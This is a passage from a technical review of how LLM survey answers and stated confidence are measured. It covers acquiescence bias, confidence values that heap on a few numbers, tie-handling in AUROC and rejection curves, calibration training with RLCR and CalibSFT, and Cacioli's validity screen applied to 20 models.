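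Researchers can also make mistakes when scoring reversed items. In the first version of their audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured agreement by subtracting the average for reversed items from the average for forward items. This gives zero for someone who agrees with everything and a high score for someone who follows the content. They also compared human answers that had already been reverse-scored with model answers that had not. After they fixed both errors, GPT-5.4 mini's excess agreement fell from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.21.

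### How much of a model's profile is style

A persona gives a model something to base its answers on. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used no personas and treated each of 56 models as one respondent. They used a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered, along with 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking, and asked each question in a fresh conversation. Researchers have used questionnaires like these to describe particular models, for example as agreeable or risk-averse.

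The test applies the formula from the previous section to each respondent's average answers to forward items, $f$, and reversed items, $r$. Let $\sigma_o^2$ be the variance of opinion across respondents and $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of style. If the two are independent and there are enough items for random noise to average out, then

$$\text{Cov}(f,r)=\sigma_s^2-\sigma_o^2,\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_s^2-\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_o^2},$$

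where $\rho$ is the correlation between respondents' forward and reversed averages. The share of the variance that comes from style is therefore $(1+\rho)/2$.

Across the five personality traits, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models. Response style therefore accounts for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations for the remaining models were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

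Suppose a model averages 3.6 out of 5 on the forward items for neuroticism and 3.4 on the reversed ones. It looks somewhat neurotic if scored on the forward items alone, but fairly calm if scored on the reversed items alone, where it gets 6 − 3.4 = 2.6. The formula gives an opinion of 0.1 and a style of 0.5, so almost all of the neuroticism that appeared on the forward items came from a tendency to choose high numbers. Meyer and colleagues found such shifts throughout their sample, including in the leading models, and point out that a researcher could produce a desired profile by choosing which items to use.

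A response style can also make a questionnaire look reliable, because psychologists usually take correlation between a scale's items as a good sign. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, well above the human figure. On scales with about equal numbers of forward and reversed items, the correlation fell to around zero. Across all 29 scales and tasks, a higher share of reversed items went with lower correlation between items, much more strongly for models (r = −0.95) than for people (r = −0.41).

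The correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reversed items that contain no negation, so misread negation doesn't explain this result, though it seems to explain some of the decision models' answers. Flattery of the user is also unlikely to be the cause, because it should push models towards agreement, and some leaned towards disagreement. More capable models did somewhat better. On the scales and tasks where forward and reversed items could be compared, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

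The 81–90% is the share of the differences between models that is due to response style, not the share of any one model's answer. If every model gave the same thoughtful description of itself and differed only slightly in its tendency to agree, the share would be 100%.

This also helps reconcile the result with the first audit, in which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a negative correlation between forward and reversed items in all 31 models they checked, averaging −0.52. They looked at the answers one model gave for different employees. A profile that suggests an employee welcomes change raises the model's answers to one kind of item and lowers its answers to the other. Models can evidently respond to content when the prompt provides some, but without a persona, most of the difference between models on these questionnaires is style.

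### What a midpoint answer can show

Frequent use of the midpoint on an agreement scale could reflect doubt, but it could also reflect a neutral position, caution that the model learned in training, or a habit of choosing the middle number whatever the statement.

Reversing the statement helps with some of these cases. If a model answers 3 to a statement and 1 to its reverse, the formula gives an opinion of 1 and a style of −1, which means a habit of disagreeing pulled mild agreement down to a 3. But an answer of 3 to both is as ambiguous from a model as from a person. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no term for a habit of choosing the midpoint. It would score a model that answered 3 to all 300 items as having a neutral personality and no response bias.

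To detect that habit, an investigator needs statements for which 3 is clearly the wrong answer. A model asked whether it agrees that seven is an even number should choose the bottom of the scale. A model playing an employee who joined six months ago should do the same for "I have worked here for many years". If the model still answers 3, it is following a habit. If it uses the endpoints for facts and the midpoint for attitudes, its midpoint answers depend on the content, but they could still come from either neutrality or trained caution. Neutrality and caution are harder to separate, because either can lead a model to answer 3 to both wordings.

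The evidence for trained caution is weak. In the follow-up, the 11 newest generative models used the endpoints for 2% of answers, compared with 4% for older models, and their answers to each item varied less across employees. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that training for assistant use may favour moderate answers, but they did not test this.

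Decision models show why the midpoint is a poor measure of doubt even when the answer depends on content. One of them, Jev 1.13, estimated how often an employee would plan work so as to finish it on time. It gave probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1% to the five options from "never" to "always". The average is 3.15, which rounds to 3, or "sometimes". A model that gave 50% to "never" and 50% to "always" would also get a 3, although it would be far less sure of the answer, and so would a model that was certain of "sometimes". Reducing the probabilities to one rounded answer discards their spread, which shows how much doubt there is. Before rounding, the decision models' average probabilities were also much closer to the employees' actual distribution of answers.

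Generative models return only one answer at a time, but an investigator can estimate the spread of answers by repeating the question. On "I don't like changes", 20 answers for the same employee had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 scale points. The repeated answers therefore stayed close together rather than alternating between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

A model that tends to choose the midpoint on attitude scales won't necessarily do so on confidence scales. The small models described earlier put nearly all their confidence reports at the top of the scale, so an investigator has to measure response style on the scale being used.

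### Whether there is a respondent to measure

These measures were all designed for people, whose opinions a response style can distort. A language model may have no comparable opinions. The statement "I like to go to parties" assumes a body and a social life, and a model's answers depend heavily on the prompt. If there is no stable respondent behind the answers, it seems odd to attribute a response style to the model.

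Meyer and colleagues treat each model in its default state as one respondent, but they leave open what should count as an individual model. They also leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or whether human questionnaires are the wrong way to find them.

Response-style indices are calculated from a table of responses, so they can be used whether or not the model has opinions. For example, if a model gives 4 to both a statement and its opposite, its answers didn't depend on which way round the statement was. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated correlations and reliability for answers from a purely statistical generator, which has no respondent behind it. The generator matched the human data on these measures better than any language model did, so good scores are not evidence that there is a respondent.

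The objection does limit how far a result generalises. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated the questionnaire under the same conditions, most models were at least as consistent as people who take a survey twice. But translating the questionnaire from Lithuanian into English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 scale points, about five times as much as repeating it. Splitting it into 12 separate requests also changed the scores, considerably for Llama 4 Maverick. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within one questionnaire than between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A measured style therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, including the prompt, language and response scale.

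The lack of a respondent behind a model's answers matters less for expressions of doubt than for personality. There may be no fact about whether a model likes parties, but if it gives an answer with 90% confidence, an investigator can check whether the answer is right.

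## Numerical confidence that settles on a few values

The simplest test of a model's stated confidence doesn't require knowing which answers are right. An investigator asks many questions, collects the numbers and counts how often each one occurs. The main statistics are the share of reports at the commonest value, the share at the three commonest, the number of distinct values, and the entropy. If a share $p_v$ of the reports have the value $v$, the entropy is

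$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v.$$

The entropy $H$ of the reported confidence values is 0 when every report is the same. With natural logarithms, $e^H$ gives an effective number of values, in which rare values count for little. A model that reports 95 half the time and 90 the other half has an effective number of 2. If it reports 95 for 90% of answers, and 90 and 100 for 5% each, it uses three values but has an effective number of about 1.5.

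In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) collected such counts for six models on general-knowledge questions (MMLU), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

| Model | Commonest value | Top three values | Distinct values | Accuracy | AUROC |
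|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 81% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 76% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 79% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 72% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 78% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 68% | 0.74 |

Every model's most common confidence value was higher than its accuracy at that value. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when its stated confidence was 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time at 95. Dai and Wang also report entropies of 0.95 to 1.88 bits, but these figures are too low to be in bits. The share of GPT-5.2's answers at each confidence value implies an entropy of at least 1.8 bits, while the published figure is 1.42.

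Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found similar clustering in three smaller models, including the recent Gemma 4 E2B. Fewer than 5% of reported confidence values were below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most wrong answers also received high values. Neither group tested the leading models of late 2026, but an investigator can easily collect the same counts for a new model.

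### How heaped reports can be informative

A model that uses only a few confidence values can still give the higher ones to answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a model gives 80 answers a confidence of 95, and 76 of them are right. It gives another 20 answers a confidence of 80, and 6 of them are right. There are 82 × 18 = 1,476 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 76 × 14 = 1,064 pairs, and 388 pairs are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 1,258 / 1,476 = 0.85, although the model uses only two values and gives one of them 80% of the time. Another model could use each value just as often but assign them at random, and its AUROC would be about 0.5, so counting how often each value appears can't distinguish the two models.

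A large heap does limit how high the AUROC can go. Let $h$ be the share of right answers that get the top number on the scale, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that do. In the best case, the model orders all its other answers perfectly. Every wrong answer outside the heap then has a lower number than every right answer, while a wrong answer in the heap can at best tie with the right answers there. This gives

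$$\text{AUROC}\le (1-f)+\tfrac12hf.$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro's published AUROC is above this limit. On GSM8K, 69.2% of the model's answers had a stated confidence of 100, and 79% of those were right, compared with 75% of all answers. So $h$ is 0.73, $f$ is 0.58 and the AUROC can't be more than about 0.63. Averaged over the three datasets, the limit is 0.62 for Gemini and 0.69 for Qwen3-30B, but Dai and Wang report 0.79 and 0.74. At least some of the published figures for these two models must be wrong. A similar check shows no contradiction for the other four models, whose most common value isn't at the top of the scale.

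Other evidence supports the point that heaped reports can carry information, though usually less. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked two models to classify texts by sentiment, topic or relevance to a search. Five values made up 92% of the reports from Qwen3-32B, which had an AUROC of 0.66, and 96% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an AUROC of 0.69. The heaps were almost as large with the models' reasoning mode turned on. Models trained to state their confidence can do better. One version of Qwen3-8B that Wang and colleagues trained this way put 92% of its reports on three values and had an AUROC of 0.81.

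### What changing the scale can show

A model may output a confidence of 95 because it often produces that number, because its answers fall near the top of any scale, or because 95 is appropriate for the item. Dai and Wang changed the scale in several ways that help separate these explanations.

One set of scales had odd limits, such as 0–73. On that scale, a model that habitually gives 95 would either answer outside the range or switch to another familiar number, such as 70. A model that habitually answers near the top of the scale would give about 69. Only a model that based its confidence on each question would give high numbers for some questions and low numbers for others on any scale.

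On a scale of 0–73, 71–83% of reports were multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 available numbers are. On 0–100, 89–97% of reports were multiples of five. On 3–38, 58–68% still were, and 9–21% of reports were clearly outside the permitted range. The preference for round numbers is therefore strong and doesn't depend on the usual endpoints. But a model that rounds, as people do, may still be responding to the items, for example by giving 70 for one and 50 for another.

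Dai and Wang also raised the lower limit to 20, 40 or 60 while keeping the top at 100. They told the model that the new lower limit meant no confidence at all, so a report of 80 on the usual scale should become 92 on 60–100. They then measured how much of each scale the middle 90% of reports covered. For GPT-5.2, these reports covered 12.4% of the 0–100 scale but only 7.2% of the 60–100 scale, or about 3 points. The reports would have covered 31% of the shorter scale if the model had kept using the same numbers, and 12.4% if it had converted its judgments in proportion. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have made fewer distinctions on the shorter scale.

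The last comparison varied the number of steps in the confidence scale, from 0–5 to 0–100. If the reports contained no information about the item, changing the scale should not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. All six models, and a seventh added for this test, scored best on 0–20. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the main measure from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Sampling with more randomness did not change the size of the improvement for either model.

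Dai and Wang calculate these scores in an unusual way, though they call their measure meta-d′, a name from Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau's 2012 work on how well people judge their own decisions. In the standard version, people choose between two possible answers, such as whether a signal was present, and rate their confidence. The researcher calculates d′, a measure of how well the choices separate the two kinds of trial. The researcher also fits a statistical model to find meta-d′, the d′ that a person with ideal insight would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of insight that adjusts for skill at the task.

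Dai and Wang's formula instead chooses one cut-off, $t$, and calculates

$$\Phi^{-1}\bigl(P(\hat c>t\mid\text{right})\bigr)-\Phi^{-1}\bigl(P(\hat c>t\mid\text{wrong})\bigr),$$

where $\hat c$ is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion to a z-score. This measures how well a single cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones. Their d′ has the same form and also comes from the confidence reports, so it doesn't measure skill at the task separately. If they calculated the ratio as written, it does not correct for how hard the questions are, and comparing it with results from people would be a mistake.

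The 0.9 cut-off also falls at a different number on each scale, such as 90 on 0–100 and 96 on 60–100. If a model says 95 for easy items and 85 for hard ones on both scales, all of its reports on 60–100 are below the cut-off. It then scores about zero on that scale, even though its numbers distinguish the items equally well on both. This may explain part of the fall in GPT-5.2's ratio from 0.92 to 0.69 on 60–100, and the advantage of 0–20 is uncertain for the same reason. AUROC would be safer for comparing scales because it needs no cut-off. It would also help to check whether the same items get low numbers on different scales, because a habit with some random variation would give low numbers to different items each time.

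### How a narrow range hides differences between items

When stated confidence barely varies, it is likely to correlate only weakly with anything else. This may largely explain why Zhang and colleagues found an average item-level correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer.

A narrow range of internal probabilities has the same effect. Suppose a model's stated confidence equals its internal probability plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the internal probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.20 across items, the correlation between stated confidence and internal probability is $0.20/\sqrt{0.20^2+0.10^2}=0.89$. If nearly all the internal probabilities are close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the correlation falls to 0.20. The model still turns probability into a number in the same way, but the probabilities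 differ little between items. An investigator can guard against this by choosing questions on which the model's internal probability varies widely.

Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of narrowing. Small base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, often stated a confidence of 8 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Large instruction-tuned models often had internal probabilities close to 1. Newer versions were not reliably better. The average correlation fell from 0.34 in Qwen2.5 to 0.22 in Qwen3, and the standard deviation of stated confidence in the 14-billion-parameter base models fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points. Both the correlation and the spread increased from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

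Across the combinations of model, task and prompt, more varied reports went with higher correlations but also with larger gaps between stated and internal confidence, so a wider spread isn't always better. The spread also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues showed base models two worked examples with the same confidence score, the models' own reports tended to bunch together. The reports varied more when the two scores differed slightly. Adding praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to internal probability.

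The correlations given earlier, 0.26 for base models and zero for instruction-tuned ones, were between averages. Across individual items, instruction-tuned models had the higher average correlation, 0.172 against 0.118 for base models, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their calibration error was clearly worse, at 0.287 against 0.191.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then estimated the probability that it was right. The table gives average stated confidence, followed by accuracy, in percent.

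| Model | Science (ARC-Easy) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 49 / 82 | 48 / 64 | 47 / 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 90 / 82 | 92 / 68 | 91 / 76 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 77 / 80 | 85 / 60 | 48 / 57 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 94 / 83 | 92 / 60 | 92 / 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 50 / 81 | 60 / 72 | 27 / 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 60 / 82 | 69 / 72 | 39 / 83 |

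Tuning raised stated confidence in all nine comparisons, while accuracy changed much less in most of them. Llama's average confidence was about 48% before tuning and 91% after, whatever the task, which suggests that tuning replaced one nearly fixed level with another. Tuned Qwen's average confidence did vary by task, but it was lowest on the task where the model was most accurate. These averages can't show whether the models distinguished between items within a task.

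Some of the increase may reflect a real change inside the models, because tuning also concentrated more of their probability on one answer in every comparison. Calibration of that probability worsened in all nine cases. Calibration of stated confidence improved in six, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result, but the change in calibration error depends heavily on the average stated confidence before tuning. Llama's error on the science questions fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percentage points. Always giving 49.2%, the base model's average, would produce an error of 33.0, and always giving 90.4% would produce an error of 8.2. The improvement therefore doesn't require the model to be any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

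### How ties distort evaluation

Confidence reports that cluster on a few values are also awkward to use and to score. On one sentiment task, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured accuracy after rejecting the answers with the lowest confidence. With 23.6% of answers rejected, the rest were 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

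An accuracy-rejection curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers at each rejection rate, and the area under it summarises how useful the confidence is. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the user has rejected everything. If there are few thresholds, the area depends a lot on how the researcher fills the gaps between them. A researcher who draws straight lines assumes that accuracy rises gradually between thresholds, whereas steps keep it at the last level a user could reach.

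The earlier example of 60 easy items with 90% accuracy and 40 hard ones with 40% accuracy shows how much this matters.

| Stated confidence | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every item | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 90% for easy items, 40% for hard ones | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The entirely formulaic report scores 0.85 with straight lines because the line runs from the real accuracy of 0.70 up to 1, a value set by convention. It scores 0.70 with steps, and the gap between the two reports is three times as large as with straight lines.

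Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same problem in a real comparison of five confidence measures with Qwen3-32B. One of the measures, agreement among four repeated answers, can take only a few values. It ranked first, with an area of 0.808, when the curve was drawn with straight lines, and last, with 0.683, when it was drawn with steps. The probability of the answer's own tokens, which has almost no ties, scored 0.723 both ways.

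They recommend steps for measures based on thresholds and describe AUROC as using steps by default. AUROC, however, should use straight lines across ties, because steps would give a constant confidence report a score of 0 or 1, depending on their direction, instead of 0.5. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) resolves ties at random, which is equivalent to counting each as half. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) likewise joins the points with straight lines.

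Ties also make calibration error depend on how the researcher groups the reports. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang calculated an error of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. On the 0–20 scale, the two methods gave 0.054 and 0.048.

### Recovering gradation from the number tokens

When a model writes "95", it has first assigned probabilities to other digits that it could have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an expected confidence:

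$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(x_i=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(x_{i+1}=d).$$

Here $x_i$ is the tens digit and $x_{i+1}$ the units digit. Suppose the tens digit has a 95% chance of being 9 and a 5% chance of being 8 on one item, and chances of 70% and 30% on another. If the units digit has an expected value of 4 in both cases, the expected confidence is 93.5 for the first item and 91 for the second, although the model may write "95" for both. The formula is approximate because the probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit that the model wrote.

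On the four classification tasks, this increased the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630. To reach 98% accuracy on the sentiment task, a user had to reject 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. But AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The extra values made it much easier to set a threshold but added little information about which answers were right. The probabilities can show that an item affects a report even when the report's text stays the same, though this effect appears to be weak.

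Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, but averaging the stated confidence from four repeated answers also spreads out the reported values. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC to 0.678 but took about four times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and weighted its votes by stated confidence. Accuracy was 78.3% when the model gave scores from 0 to 10, 75.3% with three verbal levels, and 73.1% in an ordinary vote where the prompt did not ask for confidence. This suggests that the scores helped choose between answers to the same question, though asking for confidence may also have changed the answers.

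### Why reinforcement learning has trouble with heaped reports

Developers can train a model to report better confidence by rewarding it for accurate reports. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A common reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is largest, on average, when $c$ equals the model's chance of being right.

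The model learns only about numbers that it actually produces. Wang and colleagues show this by treating each possible number as an option with probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected confidence reward for that number and $J$ the average over all numbers, the training signal for number $i$ is

$$\pi_i(u_i-J).$$

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it gives a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.30 in the other 1%, the signal in favour of 0.30 is about 0.004. If it gave the two values equally often, the signal would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. At the 1% rate, 0.30 also has only an 8% chance of appearing at all in eight attempts.

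When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward (a method called RLCR), its calibration improved, but its reported confidence stayed concentrated on a few values. Its accuracy differed by 39.1 percentage points between two mathematics benchmarks, while its average confidence differed by only 9.7. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82 on eight mathematics benchmarks but did not improve on the training questions. Those questions may be harder to discriminate because the training method keeps only the ones that the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. A concentrated starting distribution slows learning but does not entirely prevent it.

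Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times. Each answer then gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For example, if the model succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.70 and its wrong ones 0.20.

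The developers replace the model's own number in the answer with the target. Because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1, they select an equal number of examples for each target value. The model learns the confidence number from all of these examples but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it does not copy mistakes.

This stage isn't enough by itself. On GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time, calibration error increased from 3.4 to 30.6 percentage points because the model had become far too cautious. On eight tasks outside mathematics, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. But when reinforcement learning followed, both calibration and AUROC were better on average than with reinforcement learning alone, for all five methods that Wang and colleagues tried.

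Adding CalibSFT to RLCR raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the other tasks. The correlation between average confidence and accuracy across benchmarks also rose, from 0.77 to 0.96 in mathematics and from 0.51 to 0.73 elsewhere. Outside mathematics, the effective number of confidence values increased from 7 to 73 while AUROC barely improved, so much of the new variety had little to do with whether the particular answer was right.

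## Screening a set of confidence reports before interpreting it

Counting the distinct confidence values a model uses doesn't show whether it gives the low ones to its wrong answers. Clinicians read a questionnaire's validity scales before its other scores, and *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts several of those scales into a screen for language models. The screen requires only whether each answer was right and whether the model expressed high or low confidence in it.

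Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, first published the screen in April 2026. In November he replaced that paper and two companion papers with a corrected version, because errors had changed the main results. The figures below come from the corrected version unless otherwise noted.

### The indices as probabilities

The screen sorts a model's answers into four groups and counts them.

| | Right | Wrong |
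|---|---|---|
| High confidence (the model keeps its answer) | $a$ | $b$ |
| Low confidence (the model withdraws it) | $c$ | $d$ |

With $N$ answers in total, the main indices are

$$L=P(\text{keep}\mid\text{wrong})=\frac{b}{b+d},\qquad F_p=P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right})=\frac{c}{a+c},$$

$$\text{RBS}=F_p-(1-L),\qquad \text{TRIN}=\frac{\max(a+b,\;c+d)}{N}.$$

A model with a high $L$ often keeps its wrong answers, and one with a high $F_p$ often withdraws correct ones. RBS is the withdrawal rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, so it should be negative. A positive value means the model withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones. TRIN is the share of the more common response.

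Two other indices need more data. $K$ is the probability that a model bets on a wrong answer, and $F$ is the probability that it withdraws an answer to a question on which at least 85% of models keep theirs. Cacioli now uses both only descriptively.

The names come from the clinical scales, but Cacioli's versions sometimes resemble the originals only loosely. Gonzalez, Novo and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace*, describe the clinical L as detecting people who deny common shortcomings, which is a little like standing by one's mistakes. The clinical RBS detects exaggerated memory complaints and has no such parallel with Cacioli's RBS. The clinical TRIN (True Response Inconsistency) scale detects contradictions, but Cacioli's version doesn't.

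Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 400 right. It keeps 376 of the right answers and withdraws 24. Of the 100 wrong answers, it keeps 80 and withdraws 20. Then $L$ is 0.80, $F_p$ is 0.06, RBS is 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14 and TRIN is 456/500 = 0.91. The model withdraws wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones, but it keeps four out of five wrong answers. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right is 0.20.

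### The order of the screen

The screen computes the indices in a fixed order, skipping any index with fewer than ten answers of the kind it requires.

1. Leave out questions that the model did not answer and any confidence values that the software filled in.
2. If TRIN is 0.95 or more, record a warning. TRIN never decides the verdict.
3. If $F_p$ is 0.50 or more, the verdict is Invalid when the lower end of its 95% interval is above 0.40, and Indeterminate otherwise.
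4. If $L$ is 0.95 or more, the verdict is Invalid when the lower end of its interval is above 0.90, and Indeterminate otherwise.
5. If RBS is above 0, the verdict is Invalid when its interval excludes 0, and Indeterminate otherwise.
6. If none of these rules applies, the verdict is Valid only when the whole interval for RBS is below 0. If the interval includes 0, the verdict is Indeterminate, and if there are too few errors to estimate RBS, it is Uncertifiable.

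The invented model passes, because its interval for RBS runs from about −0.23 to −0.07.

### Twenty models and a mistaken default

Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models, using 524 questions from *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), which has six sets of items on subjects such as learning, attention and social reasoning. In one item, the model must say whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After each answer, the model had to choose KEEP or WITHDRAW, and then BET or NO_BET on being correct. The screen uses only the choice between KEEP and WITHDRAW.

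In April, Cacioli judged four of the models invalid. The correlation between keeping an answer and that answer being right averaged −0.20 across these four, compared with 0.18 for the valid models. Almost all of the −0.20 came from DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation was −0.80. The other three were between −0.03 and 0.05.

R1's result came from a recording error. The sixth set required free-text answers, and R1 declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions. The software recorded these refusals as KEEP and BET by default, and the grader scored them as wrong, so they looked like 71 confident mistakes. The published percentages imply the following counts.

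| DeepSeek-R1 | April, six sets | Corrected, five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, right | 24 | 24 |
| Kept, wrong | 71 | 0 |
| Withdrawn, right | 423 | 422 |
| Withdrawn, wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Correlation | −0.80 | 0.03 |

The free-text grading was unreliable for other models too, so the corrected analysis uses only the 452 two-choice questions. It classifies one model as Invalid, four as Indeterminate and 15 as Valid. The table shows the five models that did not pass and two of the 15 that did.

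| Model | Errors | $L$ | $F_p$ | Correlation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | – | 0.95 | 0.03 | Invalid |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | Indeterminate |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 27 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.19 | Valid |
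| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.29 | Valid |

R1 still fails, but for a different reason. It withdraws nearly all its answers, including 95% of the right ones, and it made only six errors, too few to tell whether it doubts its right answers more than its wrong ones. For 37% of its right answers, it chose both to withdraw the answer and to bet on it, which suggests that its withdrawals are a poor guide to its confidence.

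The indices are most useful for telling such failures apart. R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 nano all have correlations near zero, but R1 withdraws almost everything, Gemini keeps almost everything, and GPT-5.4 nano withdraws 38% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. An investigator could try a different probe with the first two, and ask GPT-5.4 nano more questions to find out whether the ten-point gap is real.

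A similar mistake affected *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), which collected numerical confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 general-knowledge questions each. When the software could not find a confidence value in an answer, it entered 50. This happened in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers, and the model's AUROC was 0.53 with these values and 0.80 without them. Anyone testing a model therefore has to check whether the model gave the recorded answer at all, which survey researchers rarely have to do with their respondents.

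### Testing the screen on invented policies

The April version classified eight artificial response policies as intended, but policies as simple as always keeping or always withdrawing are easy to recognise. A policy that keeps a random 80% of its answers is harder to recognise. Its RBS is 0 in the long run, so in any one sample the RBS is about as likely to be below 0 as above. Before the sixth rule existed, a value slightly below 0 was enough to pass, so this policy was classified as Valid about half the time.

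In November, Cacioli replaced the eight policies with 11 and simulated each 2,000 times on 500 questions. The random policy now passes 2–3% of the time and is usually rated Indeterminate. A model that keeps 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones gives a weak but real signal. It passes 77% of the time with 40 errors and 99% of the time with 150.

The April rules also rejected some good models. Suppose a model is right on 970 of 1,000 questions and withdraws exactly the other 30 answers, so that $L$ and $F_p$ are both 0 and the correlation is 1. Under one version of the screen, this model would be invalid as degenerate because it keeps 97% of its answers, and the limit for responses in one category was 95%. Under the November version, it gets only the TRIN warning and a Valid verdict. A model that was right on 995 questions and withdrew exactly the other five answers would still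 get no verdict, because five errors are too few to estimate RBS.

Passing also doesn't show that a model distinguishes between items within a task. In the earlier example, the model answered 54 of 60 trivia questions and 16 of 40 olympiad problems correctly. If it keeps every trivia answer and withdraws every olympiad answer, it has an $L$ of 0.20, an $F_p$ of 0.23 and an RBS of −0.57, so it passes easily despite treating all items within each set the same way. To rule this out, an investigator has to screen each task separately. In Cacioli's battery, GLM-5 withdrew wrong answers 59 percentage points more often than right ones in the social-reasoning set, but withdrew both equally often in the set on judging its own knowledge.

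### Too few errors to judge an accurate model

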